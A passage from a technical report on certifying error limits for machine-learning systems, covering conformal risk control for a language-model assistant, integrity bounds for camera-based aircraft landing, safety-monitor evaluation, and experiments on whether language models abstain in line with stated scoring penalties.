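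The limit may also not hold within a particular group. Suppose 300 of the 3,300 unmarked answers concern flood cover and contain 12 of the 23 failures. The overall bound is still below 1%, but 4% of the flood cover answers are wrong. The insurer can test important groups separately, but each one needs at least 299 unmarked answers for a 1% limit, and more if the insurer wants 95% confidence in all the groups at once.

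The guarantees also assume that future cases resemble the calibration data. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, applied thresholds from one dataset to another where the models' overall error rate exceeded the limit. The selective error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 of these transfers. The guarantees also cover only what the grader labels as a failure. Dong and Shinnou counted a TriviaQA answer as right if its text was similar enough to the reference, so a wrong answer with similar wording could count as right.

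### When no threshold meets the limit

Sometimes no threshold can pass, however much data the tester collects. If a share μ of all outputs are failures, even a perfect signal has to put warnings on at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of the outputs to bring the selective error rate down to α. System A fails on 10% of its outputs, so meeting a 1% limit would require warnings on at least 9.1%. Under the insurer's requirements of 80% coverage and a 1% limit, no signal can rescue a model that is wrong on more than 20.8% of questions.

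Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, signal and limit, using six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The limits were strict, and the most successful of three bounds gave a passing threshold for only 80 combinations. In many of the others, the models were wrong too often. On one set of factual questions, their average error rate was 80%.

A designer can use the observed error rates to find out why a test failed. If an observed rate is well below the limit but its upper bound is above the limit, the sample is probably too small. If the observed rates exceed the limit at every useful level of coverage, the designer needs a better signal or a better model. Labeling more examples for system A at its current threshold would probably just confirm an error rate of around 2.4%.

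After collecting more labels, the tester should either run the new test on those labels alone or have planned for the extra attempt before the first test, with a smaller δ for each attempt. Otherwise the tester could keep adding data until a threshold passes by luck. Raising the limit from 1% to 2% would also require new data, and the people responsible for the original requirement would have to agree. Until a threshold passes, the insurer should send every question to a specialist.

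## Validating alerts against failures too rare to count

Showing an error rate below 1% takes 299 unmarked answers without a failure. Aviation authorities allow an integrity risk of 2 in 10 million per approach, and by the same calculation, showing that a system meets this limit takes about 15 million approaches without a silent failure. At 150 seconds each, that is 71 years of continuous flying. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 24 million approaches, and any change to the system would restart the count.

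The forklifts' fleet-wide limit of 1 silent failure in 10 million hours has the same problem, because to show that they meet it, fifty forklifts would have to run for 150 years without a silent failure. A simulator could run the trials faster, but the result would cover only the faults its programmers thought to include.

### Dividing the risk into parts that testers can measure

Navigation engineers split the rare event into more common ones. A silent failure caused by a fault, such as a jump in a satellite's clock, requires the fault to occur and the alert to miss it. If a fault occurs in 4 of 10,000 approaches and the alert misses 1.25% of faults, such a failure occurs in 5 of every million approaches.

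Showing that figure directly would take about 600,000 approaches without a silent failure, while testing its two parts separately takes about 7,500 approaches without a fault and 239 injected faults, all detected. Each of the two separate tests has 95% confidence, so their combined confidence is at least 90%.

The full method has six steps:

1. List the faults that could cause a dangerous error.
2. Give each fault a prior probability, using past records where they exist.
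3. Describe ordinary measurement errors with a distribution that overstates how often large ones occur.
4. Divide the permitted risk between the faults and the ordinary errors.
5. Inject faults to check that the alert detects them.
6. Monitor the system in service for faults that are missing from the list or more common than assumed.

The same reasoning can help with the forklift. If the camera software misses a person once in 1,000 hours, and the laser scanner misses one in 10,000 of the people the camera misses, both miss the same person once in 10 million hours. But dust or steam could affect both devices at once, so the scanner's average miss rate could be much lower than its miss rate when the camera fails. Testers therefore have to measure the scanner's miss rate in those cases.

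### Bounding ordinary errors conservatively

Measurements contain noise even when nothing is faulty. If position error follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, the protection level is K × σ, where K depends on the permitted risk. For a risk of 2 in 10 million, K is 5.2. A standard deviation of 5 m gives a protection level of 26 m, which is within the 50 m vertical alert limit for an APV-I approach.

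Trilles and colleagues point out that errors in satellite measurements are generally not Gaussian, especially the largest ones. Engineers therefore use an overbound, usually a wider Gaussian, that gives errors beyond any given size, in either direction, at least as much probability as the real distribution does. If the measurement errors are independent and each has a symmetric distribution with a single peak at zero, combining their overbounds gives an overbound for the position error.

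Checking a single error size isn't enough. Suppose two independent errors are each always 1.9 m in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m exceeds 1.96 m in either direction in 5% of cases, and neither error ever does, so both appear safe. But half the time the errors have the same sign and add up to 3.8 m, while the Gaussian for the sum exceeds 2.77 m in either direction in only 5% of cases.

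The largest errors are the hardest to check because they rarely appear in any sample. Trilles and colleagues describe a method of using data for the common errors and assuming the worst about the rest. It gives a finite protection level only if the unobserved part has a very small probability, roughly the integrity risk divided by the number of error sources. With eight sources and a risk of 2 in 10 million, that is 2.5 in 100 million per source, and showing it would take about 120 million independent measurements. Engineers rarely use this method and often assume that the overbound holds for errors of any size, so even in satellite navigation the stated integrity risk rests partly on an assumption that sampling hasn't confirmed.

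### Testing runway corners for consistency

Researchers at Stanford and Airbus have adapted this approach to neural networks that help aircraft land using a camera. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that locates the four corners of a runway in an image and gives a standard deviation for each coordinate. A program then finds the aircraft position and orientation that best match those corners.

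The runway's real dimensions are known, so the system can calculate where the corners should appear from its estimated position. The residuals are the differences between these calculated corners and the ones the network found. Four corners provide eight coordinates, two more than the system needs to solve for the six unknowns in position and orientation. If the network badly misplaces one corner, usually no position and orientation will fit all four, and the residuals become large.

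The test divides each residual r by its standard deviation σ and adds the squares:

s = Σ (r/σ)²

If the network's errors are Gaussian and its standard deviations are correct, s follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. The chance that s exceeds a threshold t when there is no fault is then e^(−t/2). For a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, t is 23.0.

The false alarm rate is accurate only if the standard deviations are. Valentin and colleagues found that their network was slightly overconfident, and that its standard deviations would have to rise by about 20% to match its errors. Without that correction, s is 44% too large on average, which would increase false alarms from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3,000. Standard deviations that are too large would reduce false alarms but make the test miss more faults. The paper's printed algorithm also reverses the comparison, so it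 would reject normal images and accept faulty ones, but the text describes the correct rule.

### Large errors that pass the test

A fault is dangerous if it causes a large error and still passes the test. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, therefore define integrity risk as a joint probability:

P(|error| > alert limit and s < t)

Very small faults pass the test but do little harm, and very large ones almost never pass. In this invented example, the alert limit is 40 m. Without noise, a fault in one corner moves the estimated position by 10 m for each unit it adds to the length of the residual, √s.

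| Error caused by the fault | Chance that the test misses it | Above the alert limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | Over 99% | No |
| 50 m | 38% | Yes |
| 70 m | 1% | Yes |
| 100 m | Below 1 in a million | Yes |

Fault injection should cover a range of fault sizes, including those just above the alert limit, because a tester who injected only 100 m faults would conclude that the test was nearly perfect.

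Some faults pass the test however large they are. Suppose the network places all four corners where they would appear if the aircraft were 100 m further left. The program then calculates a position 100 m too far left, and the residuals are zero because the corners fit that position perfectly. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect perfectly correlated pixel errors. Bruvik and colleagues add that the protection level is infinite without assumptions about which faults can occur, since a consistent fault could move the position any distance without leaving a residual.

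Bruvik and colleagues get a finite bound by limiting the number of faulty runway corners. Calculating the position and orientation takes six numbers, and each corner provides two, so three of the four corners must be correct and only one can be faulty. This is a strong restriction, because they give a misidentified runway edge as an example of a fault, and mistaking where the runway ends would usually move two corners at once.

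### Constructing a protection level

The construction has six steps, shown here with the values that Bruvik and colleagues use in their case study.

1. Set the permitted risk at 1 in 100,000, and assign half to ordinary noise and half to faults.
2. Assume that each corner is faulty in 1 of 10,000 images, independently of the others. About 4 in 10,000 images then have one faulty corner.
3. Divide the risk assigned to faults by this rate. The result, 0.000005/0.0004 = 1.25%, is the largest share of faults that the test may miss.
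4. Find the size of fault that the test misses 1.25% of the time. With a threshold of 23.0, this fault adds about 7.0 to the length of the residual.
5. For each corner, find the direction of fault that moves the position furthest for a given residual, and call the largest ratio g.
6. Add an allowance for ordinary noise, K × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the estimated position. For half the permitted risk, K is about 4.6.

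The protection level is therefore

PL = 7.0g + 4.6σ

If g is 10 m and σ is 20 m, the protection level is 70 + 92 = 162 m. The crew can use the camera for navigation only when the alert limit is larger. The calculation gives a separate bound for each direction and each angle of the aircraft.

The fault rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption. Bruvik and colleagues note that historical monitoring data support the fault rates for satellites, but no such data exist for a neural network's corner predictions. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the 7.0 in the formula would rise only to about 8.0. But the chance of two faulty corners, which the four-corner method doesn't cover, would rise a hundredfold to 6 in a million, more than half the permitted risk. Above a fault rate of about 1.3 in 1,000, these double faults alone would account for all the permitted risk, so no finite protection level would exist.

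Even these figures depend on corners failing independently. If a confusing runway marking caused two corners to fail together in 1 of 100,000 images, that alone would equal the permitted risk.

Fault rates can also vary with conditions. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, group images by conditions such as weather, type of street and time of day. They calculate the share that the driving software misreads in each group, then add a margin for sampling error. The margin is proportional to √(γ(1 − γ)/n), where γ is the observed error rate and n is the number of images. This formula is unsuitable for rare failures because the margin is zero for any group with no observed errors, however few images it has. An exact binomial upper bound stays above zero for such a group.

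Any measured fault rate applies only to images like those in the test. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats checks on the input distribution as a prerequisite for guaranteeing performance on new data. The report, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the company Daedalean, is non-binding.

### What the landing studies measured and simulated

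Valentin and colleagues measured a real network's errors on 1,261 runway images. They had cropped each image to contain the whole runway, but a working system would have to find the runway first. Three versions of the network located the corners with average errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels. For the version they used in the fault test, the values of s on normal images closely followed the chi-square distribution.

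The researchers simulated the fault by taking the network's predictions and moving the far end of the runway by 184 m. The resulting values of s were clearly separate from the normal ones. This shows that the test can detect one large, inconsistent fault, but the paper gives no detection rate or results for smaller shifts.

The pixel errors may also be larger on unfamiliar runways. Valentin and colleagues split their images at random. Dario and colleagues used the same collection but kept all images of a runway in the same split, to avoid leaking information from training into validation.

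For their case study, Bruvik and colleagues simulated a runway 3 km long and 50 m wide, a camera facing it, and Gaussian noise of 1 pixel in each coordinate. They used no network or photographs. These are the protection levels for position along the runway.

| Points located | Distance from runway | What the program estimates | Protection level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 km | Position and orientation | Over 700 m |
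| 4 | 2 km | Position only | Below 140 m |
| 4 | 1 km | Position and orientation | Over 400 m |
| 20 | 1 km | Position and orientation | About 32 m |
| 30 | 1 km | Position and orientation | Below 26 m |

Distance along the runway is hard to estimate because the view from straight ahead changes little as the aircraft moves forward. The sideways and vertical bounds were much smaller, at 24 to 52 m for four corners when the program estimated both position and orientation. According to the paper, supplying the orientation from another instrument reduced all the position bounds roughly tenfold at 2 km, but the figures for the runway direction show a smaller drop. The reduced bounds don't allow for errors in that instrument.

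With four corners, the system would be unavailable under the 40 m horizontal alert limit for APV-I. Twenty points would bring the bound along the runway below 40 m at 1 km, but the study permits 50 times the risk of 2 in 10 million that applies to APV-I.

Bruvik and colleagues show that, with many points, the noise part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and the fault part in proportion to 1/n^(3/4), where n is the number of points. This assumes that each extra point adds independent information, which is doubtful when one network locates all the points in the same image. More points also mean more chances of a fault. With 30 points, about 4 images in every million would have two faulty points, which would use over 40% of the permitted risk unless the method also monitors double faults. Bruvik and colleagues say that operational use would require a limit on the real network's fault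 rate and a check of its calibration.

### Measuring what a monitor catches

Where failures are common enough to count, testers can measure a monitor directly. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, compare a system with and without its monitor on three measures:

- Safety Gain is the amount of hazard that the monitor removes.
- Residual Hazard is the amount that remains.
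- Availability Cost is the amount of useful operation lost because of the monitor.

Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the hazard without a monitor. Dario and colleagues use a simpler version that counts images. Safety Gain is the fraction of all images with a failure and a warning, Residual Hazard is the fraction with a failure and no warning, and Availability Cost is the fraction with a correct output and a warning. Residual Hazard then equals the silent failure rate. System A scores 0.08, 0.02 and 0.07 on the three measures, and system B scores 0.015, 0.085 and 0.135.

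The test used a small runway detector on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that it hadn't seen in training. An image counted as a failure if the detector missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there, or drew a box whose overlap with the correct one was less than 70% of the area the two boxes cover together. The last column shows Residual Hazard divided by the share of images without a warning.

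| Monitor | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Training distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected 48% of the failures, but also 39% of the correct outputs. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 41% of the failures. The detector was therefore wrong almost as often on images that passed all three monitors as it was without any monitors. The model-scope monitor separated failures from correct outputs best, and adding the other two cut the selective error rate only from 18.1% to 17.7%.

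Part of the Availability Cost is intentional. The test set included images from outside the specified range of approaches, and the operating-conditions monitor is supposed to reject those even if the detector is right. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is too low for safety-critical use.

They also corrupted the test images with five effects, each at three levels of severity. They left the operating-conditions monitor out of this test because it checks the aircraft's position and orientation, which the corruption doesn't change. These are three of the fifteen results.

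| Corruption | Hazard without monitors | Training distribution: Residual Hazard | Training distribution: Availability Cost | Model scope: Residual Hazard | Model scope: Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe noise | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.769 | 0.085 |
| Medium fog | 0.261 | 0.062 | 0.587 | 0.204 | 0.086 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 0.326 | 0.108 |

The training-distribution monitor rejected every image in five of the fifteen tests, including severe noise, where this removed all the hazard. In medium fog it rejected 79% of the images, although the detector was right on 74% of them. Dario and colleagues consider high rejection rates acceptable here because such images are rare in practice, but that argument is weaker for an aircraft that needs the camera in fog.

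Under medium frosted blur, the training-distribution monitor caught 16% of the failures and rejected 22% of the correct outputs, which is worse than rejecting outputs at random. The model-scope monitor, which did best on ordinary images, never caught more than about a third of the failures in any of the fifteen tests.

### From wrong images to accidents

Counting images doesn't measure what the system does after a warning. Guerin and colleagues show how much this can matter, using a driving simulator in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. They ran 53 simulations with faults injected into the camera images, such as smoke, sun flare and missing blocks of pixels. If the monitor gave a warning, the car stopped for the rest of the run.

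| What the researchers counted | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three-quarters of the detection errors but prevented only half the accidents. Without the monitor, accidents occurred in only about eight runs (15%), so the 95% confidence interval for the share prevented is wide, from about 16% to 84%. A single false alarm could end a whole run, so a small number of them eliminated most of the driving time.

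False alarms can also be dangerous. In another experiment, a drone had to choose an emergency landing area from a camera image, and a monitor rejected areas that looked unsafe. If no area remained, the drone would stop its motors and open a parachute wherever it was. The monitor caught about 81% of the unsafe areas, but when Guerin and colleagues assessed where the drone would land, the monitor had removed only about a third of the hazard. Rejecting a safe area could leave the drone with a worse option. If the fallback carries its own risks, testers have to include the harm from false alarms in the Residual Hazard.

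### What language models lack

None of these studies calculates a protection level for a language model. Valentin and colleagues suggest that their consistency test could work for many machine learning systems whose outputs must satisfy known constraints. But a protection level needs redundant measurements, a known relationship between them, and fault probabilities. Language models usually lack all three, though this is an inference from how the method works, not a finding of these studies.

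Ten sampled answers all come from one model, so they are not ten independent measurements. If an error repeats in every sample, like those that Tan and colleagues studied, comparing the samples won't reveal it, just as comparing the four corners of a runway won't reveal an error that moves them all together.

The runway's dimensions determine where its corners can appear together, but most questions have no equation that a correct answer must satisfy. Invoice extraction is one exception, because a program can check that the extracted items add up to the extracted total. This check would expose a single misread amount, but it wouldn't detect that the model had read the wrong invoice, since those amounts would also add up.

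Fault probabilities are even harder to estimate. A designer would need a nearly complete list of the ways a model can give a wrong answer, and would need to know how often each occurs and how likely several are to occur together. Those rates could change with the questions users ask or with the next version of the model.

The insurer therefore can't calculate an error bound of 2 in 10 million for its assistant the way navigation engineers do. Sampling could support a limit of 1 in 10,000, but only if the insurer checked about 30,000 unmarked answers and found no failures. To protect against rarer errors, the insurer needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model, such as a rule that sends every claim above a certain amount to a specialist. It can then separately measure how often the assistant is wrong on those claims and how often the specialist misses the error.

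## Testing whether language models abstain when they should

The insurer could also let its assistant decide for itself when to say "I don't know". This requires no access to token probabilities and no second model. But the insurer then has to test whether the assistant declines the right questions, and whether it declines more questions when errors have worse consequences.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

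Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing a date correctly, guessing scores 0.05 points on average and abstaining scores zero. Guessing every time therefore gives the best expected score, and a developer who selects models by this score will tend to select ones that guess. More capable models won't remove the problem because, as OpenAI points out, some questions are impossible to answer, so accuracy can never reach 100%.

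Suppose systems A and B abstain on every output that carries a warning. Accuracy falls from 90% to 83% for A and to 76.5% for B, so both rank below a system that never abstains on accuracy. Under the earlier calculation, with a penalty of 3 points per error, A scores 0.77 and B scores 0.51, compared with 0.60 for a system that never abstains.

### Two scores from one leaderboard

Artificial Analysis calculates the index and the hallucination rate on its AA-Omniscience leaderboard as follows:

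index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

These are the results for A and B, and for three systems that give the same underlying answers but abstain differently.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 830 | 20 | 150 | 81 | 11.8% |
| System B | 765 | 85 | 150 | 68 | 36.2% |
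| Never declines | 900 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 100% |
| Declines half at random | 450 | 50 | 500 | 40 | 9.1% |
| Declines 99% at random | 9 | 1 | 990 | 0.8 | 0.1% |

Declining half the questions at random gives a lower hallucination rate than A's well-chosen abstentions, because every declined question enlarges the denominator. This may be how the very small MiniCPM5-1B got the lowest rate on the leaderboard.

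The index resists this trick, but its penalty of one point is too small for many uses. It puts A only one point ahead of the system that never declines. With a penalty of 9, A would average 0.65 points per question and the other system zero. A buyer can recalculate the score for any penalty L from the published accuracy a and hallucination rate h, because the share of wrong answers is h(1 − a):

score = a − L × h × (1 − a)

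For A with L = 9, this gives 0.83 − 9 × 0.118 × 0.17 = 0.65. But the model answered without being told this penalty, so the result doesn't show whether it would have abstained more often if the prompt had stated it.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) proposes telling the model how the test will score it. This "open rubric" states a threshold t in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns t. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p on average, so the model should answer only when p is above t.

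This is the L/(1 + L) rule on a different scale. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for an error. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% therefore correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9.

At a threshold of 75%, the prompt's scale gives A 0.94, B 0.88 and a system that never abstains 0.90. These gaps are a quarter as large as on the penalty scale. The scores below all use the penalty scale, on which a system that always abstains scores zero.

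Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models at four thresholds on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a consistency-based mitigation. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) quotes the models' scores without the mitigation at the two higher penalties.

| | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
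| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |

Every model would have scored better by declining every question. The scores also limit how often each model can have been wrong. For example, with a penalty of 9, Gemini's share of right answers minus nine times its share of wrong answers was −1.50, so it must have answered at least 17% of the questions wrongly (if it got none right) and at most 25% (if it never abstained). Newer models may do better.

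A model can score just below zero by declining almost every question, so such a score doesn't mean that the model is nearly good enough. Moon gave 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of the test, to OLMo 3 7B, a small open model. With a penalty of 3, it declined 176 questions and got the other 24 wrong. Its score was −0.36, close to GPT-5's −0.31, although the two tests used different questions and graders.

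### What following a threshold requires

A model may abstain more because of how the prompt is worded, even if it ignores the threshold. Moon therefore separates three requirements:

- The model must treat abstaining as a possible reply.
- It must compare the threshold with its probability of being right.
- It must have a useful estimate of that probability and act on it.

Moon tested each requirement on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Each model came in three versions from successive stages of post-training, for 12 in total. The tests used 500 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from PopQA, whose subjects range from well known to obscure.

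With a stated penalty of 3, all 12 versions scored below zero, between −1.08 and −0.23. Poor knowledge may explain part of this, since the models got only 35% to 61% of the questions right when they had to answer. The three separate tests help show what else went wrong.

### Naming the abstention reply

For the first test, Moon added a line to the prompt: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The next table shows how often the models abstained on 500 of the questions, with and without this line.

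| | No line: 50% threshold | No line: 75% | No line: 90% | With line: 50% threshold | With line: 75% | With line: 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, final version | 80% | 70% | 68% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3, final version | 8% | 4% | 3% | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 20% | 19% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 17% | 19% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 | 17% | 16% | 14% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

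At a threshold of 75%, the line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% with the line in place lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Even when the prompt stated no threshold, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%. A tester who had compared only the prompt with no rule and the prompt with the full instructions would have concluded that the models responded strongly to the penalty.

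Abstention had little room to rise from 93%, so the small change could be a ceiling effect. But without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points. Four other models, including Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, had plenty of room to rise because they abstained on 38% to 66% of the questions with the line, yet their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points.

Other changes in wording also had larger effects than the threshold. With the threshold at 75%, the models abstained 24% of the time when the prompt gave the rule as point penalties, and 35% and 10% of the time under two paraphrases. Asking for a reply of a few words lowered abstention to 9%. When the prompt gave no threshold and told the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, they abstained 55% of the time.

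Moon also looked for decisions that no fixed belief could explain. If a model declines a question at a threshold of 75%, it shouldn't answer the same question at 90%. Without the added line, an average of 13.5% of questions had at least one such reversal across five thresholds. For the final version of OLMo 3, 40.1% did. Some reversals may be noise, and the stated threshold could itself change a model's belief. With the line, only 0.2% to 7.6% of questions had a reversal.

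The models' behaviour with the line could therefore reflect low confidence rather than poor decisions. A model that estimates its chance of being right at less than 50% on almost every question should decline those questions at every threshold. The final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at the lowest threshold, and would have answered 32% of those correctly. It underestimated its chances on many individual questions, but its decisions were mostly consistent with its estimates.

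### Supplying the probability

A model may fail to follow a threshold because it doesn't know how likely it is to be right. The second test removes this difficulty by giving the model a probability. Moon showed each model one of its own answers, a stated probability that the answer was correct, and the scoring rule, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The test covered 50 questions, with stated probabilities from 20% to 95%.

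If the stated probability is 80%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. If it is 40% or 95%, the decision should be the same at both thresholds. Moon measured how much the chance of giving the answer fell between the two thresholds when the decision should change, and subtracted the fall when it shouldn't. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 versions averaged 0.037.

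This measure heavily penalizes models that shift gradually between answering and abstaining. Such a model could score only 0.22 even if its thresholds were in the right places. The final version of OLMo 3 responded to the threshold, but too little. When the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, the stated probability at which it gave the answer half the time rose only from 55% to 68%. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 relied about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability, so the test didn't fully isolate how they used the threshold.

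The models did better when Moon removed the question and answer and described only the quiz and the probability. The average rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 versions scored 0.30 to 0.51. The models could apply some of the rule in the abstract, but mostly failed to when the prompt included their own answer.

Even a model that succeeds when it is given a probability may not do so on ordinary questions. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31 on a shorter, 20-question version of the test. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention on ordinary questions by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, respectively.

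### Whether the models declined the right questions

The third test compares each model's abstentions with those based on P(True), the model's own check of its answer, at the same coverage. If a model declined 200 questions, Moon counted how many of the withheld answers were right, then counted the right answers among the 200 with the lowest P(True) scores.

For every 100 abstentions, the models withheld about 7 more right answers than they would have if they had used P(True) to decide when to abstain, with a 95% interval of 1 to 12. The difference varied from 19 more in one version to 29 fewer in another. The models withheld about 6 fewer right answers per 100 abstentions than they would have using P(IK), the model's prediction of whether it knows the answer, but that interval included zero.

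These results are fragile because changing the threshold in the prompt also changed some answers. When Moon used only questions whose answer stayed the same between two prompts, the gap with P(True) fell from 7 to about 1. When Moon graded the answers the models gave under each threshold, the gap rose to about 15. A tester who finds a gap of this size should calculate it both ways before attributing it to the model's judgement.

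### How the grader counts abstentions

The choice of grader affected the third test even more. Moon's main grader was a language model that judged whether a reply attempted an answer. A simpler program counted a reply as an abstention only if its first sentence contained a phrase such as "I don't know" or "not sure". At the 75% threshold, the language model counted 5% of replies from the final Tulu 3 as abstentions, while the program counted 0.2%.

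With the program as grader, only four of the 12 versions had enough abstentions for the comparison with P(True). On those four, the gap was about 30 right answers per 100 abstentions, compared with 10 when the language model was the grader. The program was probably less accurate, since it agreed with checked labels on 84% of a random sample of 240 replies, while the language model agreed on 97%. The main findings about thresholds held under both graders.

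Counting unfinished replies as abstentions can cause a larger mistake. Moon tested an early version of SmolLM3 that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, and 99% of its replies hit the length limit. The grader counted most of these as abstentions, so the model scored 0.158 with a penalty of 3, better than any of the 12 main versions. This score doesn't measure whether the model can recognise its own errors. A tester should record replies that hit the limit separately, then check how the score changes if they count as errors.

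### Whether larger models respond better

Moon's results come mostly from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models have responded to stated thresholds in other studies. All four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, and so did the four that Kumaran and colleagues tested. But a model can abstain more as the threshold rises without following the threshold it is given. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of Kumaran and colleagues' questions when the stated threshold was only 10%.

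*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not by the amount that would maximise their score. The models made better choices when a separate prompt posed the decision alone, or when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. Wang and colleagues found almost no response to the penalty, but the two studies used different questions and wordings, so model size alone may not explain the disagreement.

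In *I-CALM* (2026), Zong, Li and colleagues prompted models to state their confidence, listed the points for answering and abstaining, and encouraged truthful replies. The models responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. This seems to contradict Moon's results, because the threshold in the open rubric is the reward for abstaining, and raising it had little effect. Moon suggests that both results can be true if models respond to whether abstaining earns any points but respond only weakly to how many.

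A larger model can also abstain usefully without adjusting to the threshold. With a penalty of 3, OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters scored 0.33, while the 7-billion version scored −0.80. But the larger model abstained on 40%, 36% and 37% of questions at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. It was better at choosing which questions to decline, but its abstention rate would still be wrong for a customer whose errors were much more or much less harmful.

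Moon varied the threshold in only two formats, used short factual questions, and took each model's most likely reply instead of sampling. The 12 versions share training data and methods, so they are not independent evidence. The study is a good reason to test a commercial model for the same problem, but it isn't enough to predict the result.

### Questions that nobody could answer

These tests use questions with known answers, so whether a model should abstain depends on what it knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models abstain on questions that no model should answer, however capable, such as those with missing information, false premises or no known answer. Training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24% on average. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

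Reasoning models need careful grading in such tests, because a reply cut off mid-reasoning can be mistaken for an abstention. In Moon's small trial on 100 answerable questions, the grader counted OLMo 3 Think as abstaining on 35% at a threshold of 75% and on 38% at 90%. These figures include replies that ran out of space while the model was still reasoning, which made up 17% and 22% of all replies. Without them, abstention was 18% and 16%, so the slight rise with the threshold disappears. With a penalty of 3 per error, counting the unfinished replies as errors would lower the score from −0.43 to −0.94.

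### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't follow a stated threshold, a designer can make it answer every question and have a separate program withhold the doubtful answers. Moon tested this kind of external threshold with recalibrated P(True). The next table compares it with the prompt that named the abstention reply, averaged over the 12 versions. The last column shows how many more points per question the external threshold scored.

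| Penalty | Coverage: prompt | Coverage: external threshold | Selective error rate: prompt | Selective error rate: external threshold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 46% | 18% | 29% | 0.134 |
| 3 | 9% | 17% | 16% | 18% | 0.016 |
| 9 | 8% | 4% | 19% | 11% | 0.063 |

With the external threshold, the models answered fewer questions as the penalty rose, which the method guarantees. The threshold's clearest advantage was at a penalty of 1, where the prompt made the models far too cautious. At a penalty of 3, the interval for the gain included zero, and at 9, changing the grades of about three replies per version would have erased the gain.

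The gain at a penalty of 1 probably came from answering more questions rather than choosing better ones. When Moon compared the same number of answers from each method, P(True) was only 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate, and every interval for the difference included zero. Perfect selection would have scored 0.47 at every penalty. The external threshold scored about 0.18, 0.05 and 0.01, so it missed most of the possible benefit.

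The recalibration in the table used labels from the same test questions, but excluded each answer's own label when setting its probability. The results were worse when the labels came from a different dataset. After recalibration on TriviaQA, using the external threshold led to answers on 29% of PopQA questions at a penalty of 3 and a score below zero, about 0.28 points below the prompt's. Each of those answers had an estimated probability of more than 75% of being right, but fewer than 75% of them were right.

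In the opposite direction, recalibration on PopQA made the threshold too cautious on TriviaQA, but the threshold still beat the prompt by about 0.21 points at a penalty of 1. A mismatch is therefore most harmful when the new questions are harder than the calibration data suggest. Skipping recalibration was worse than either, scoring −0.40 at a penalty of 3.

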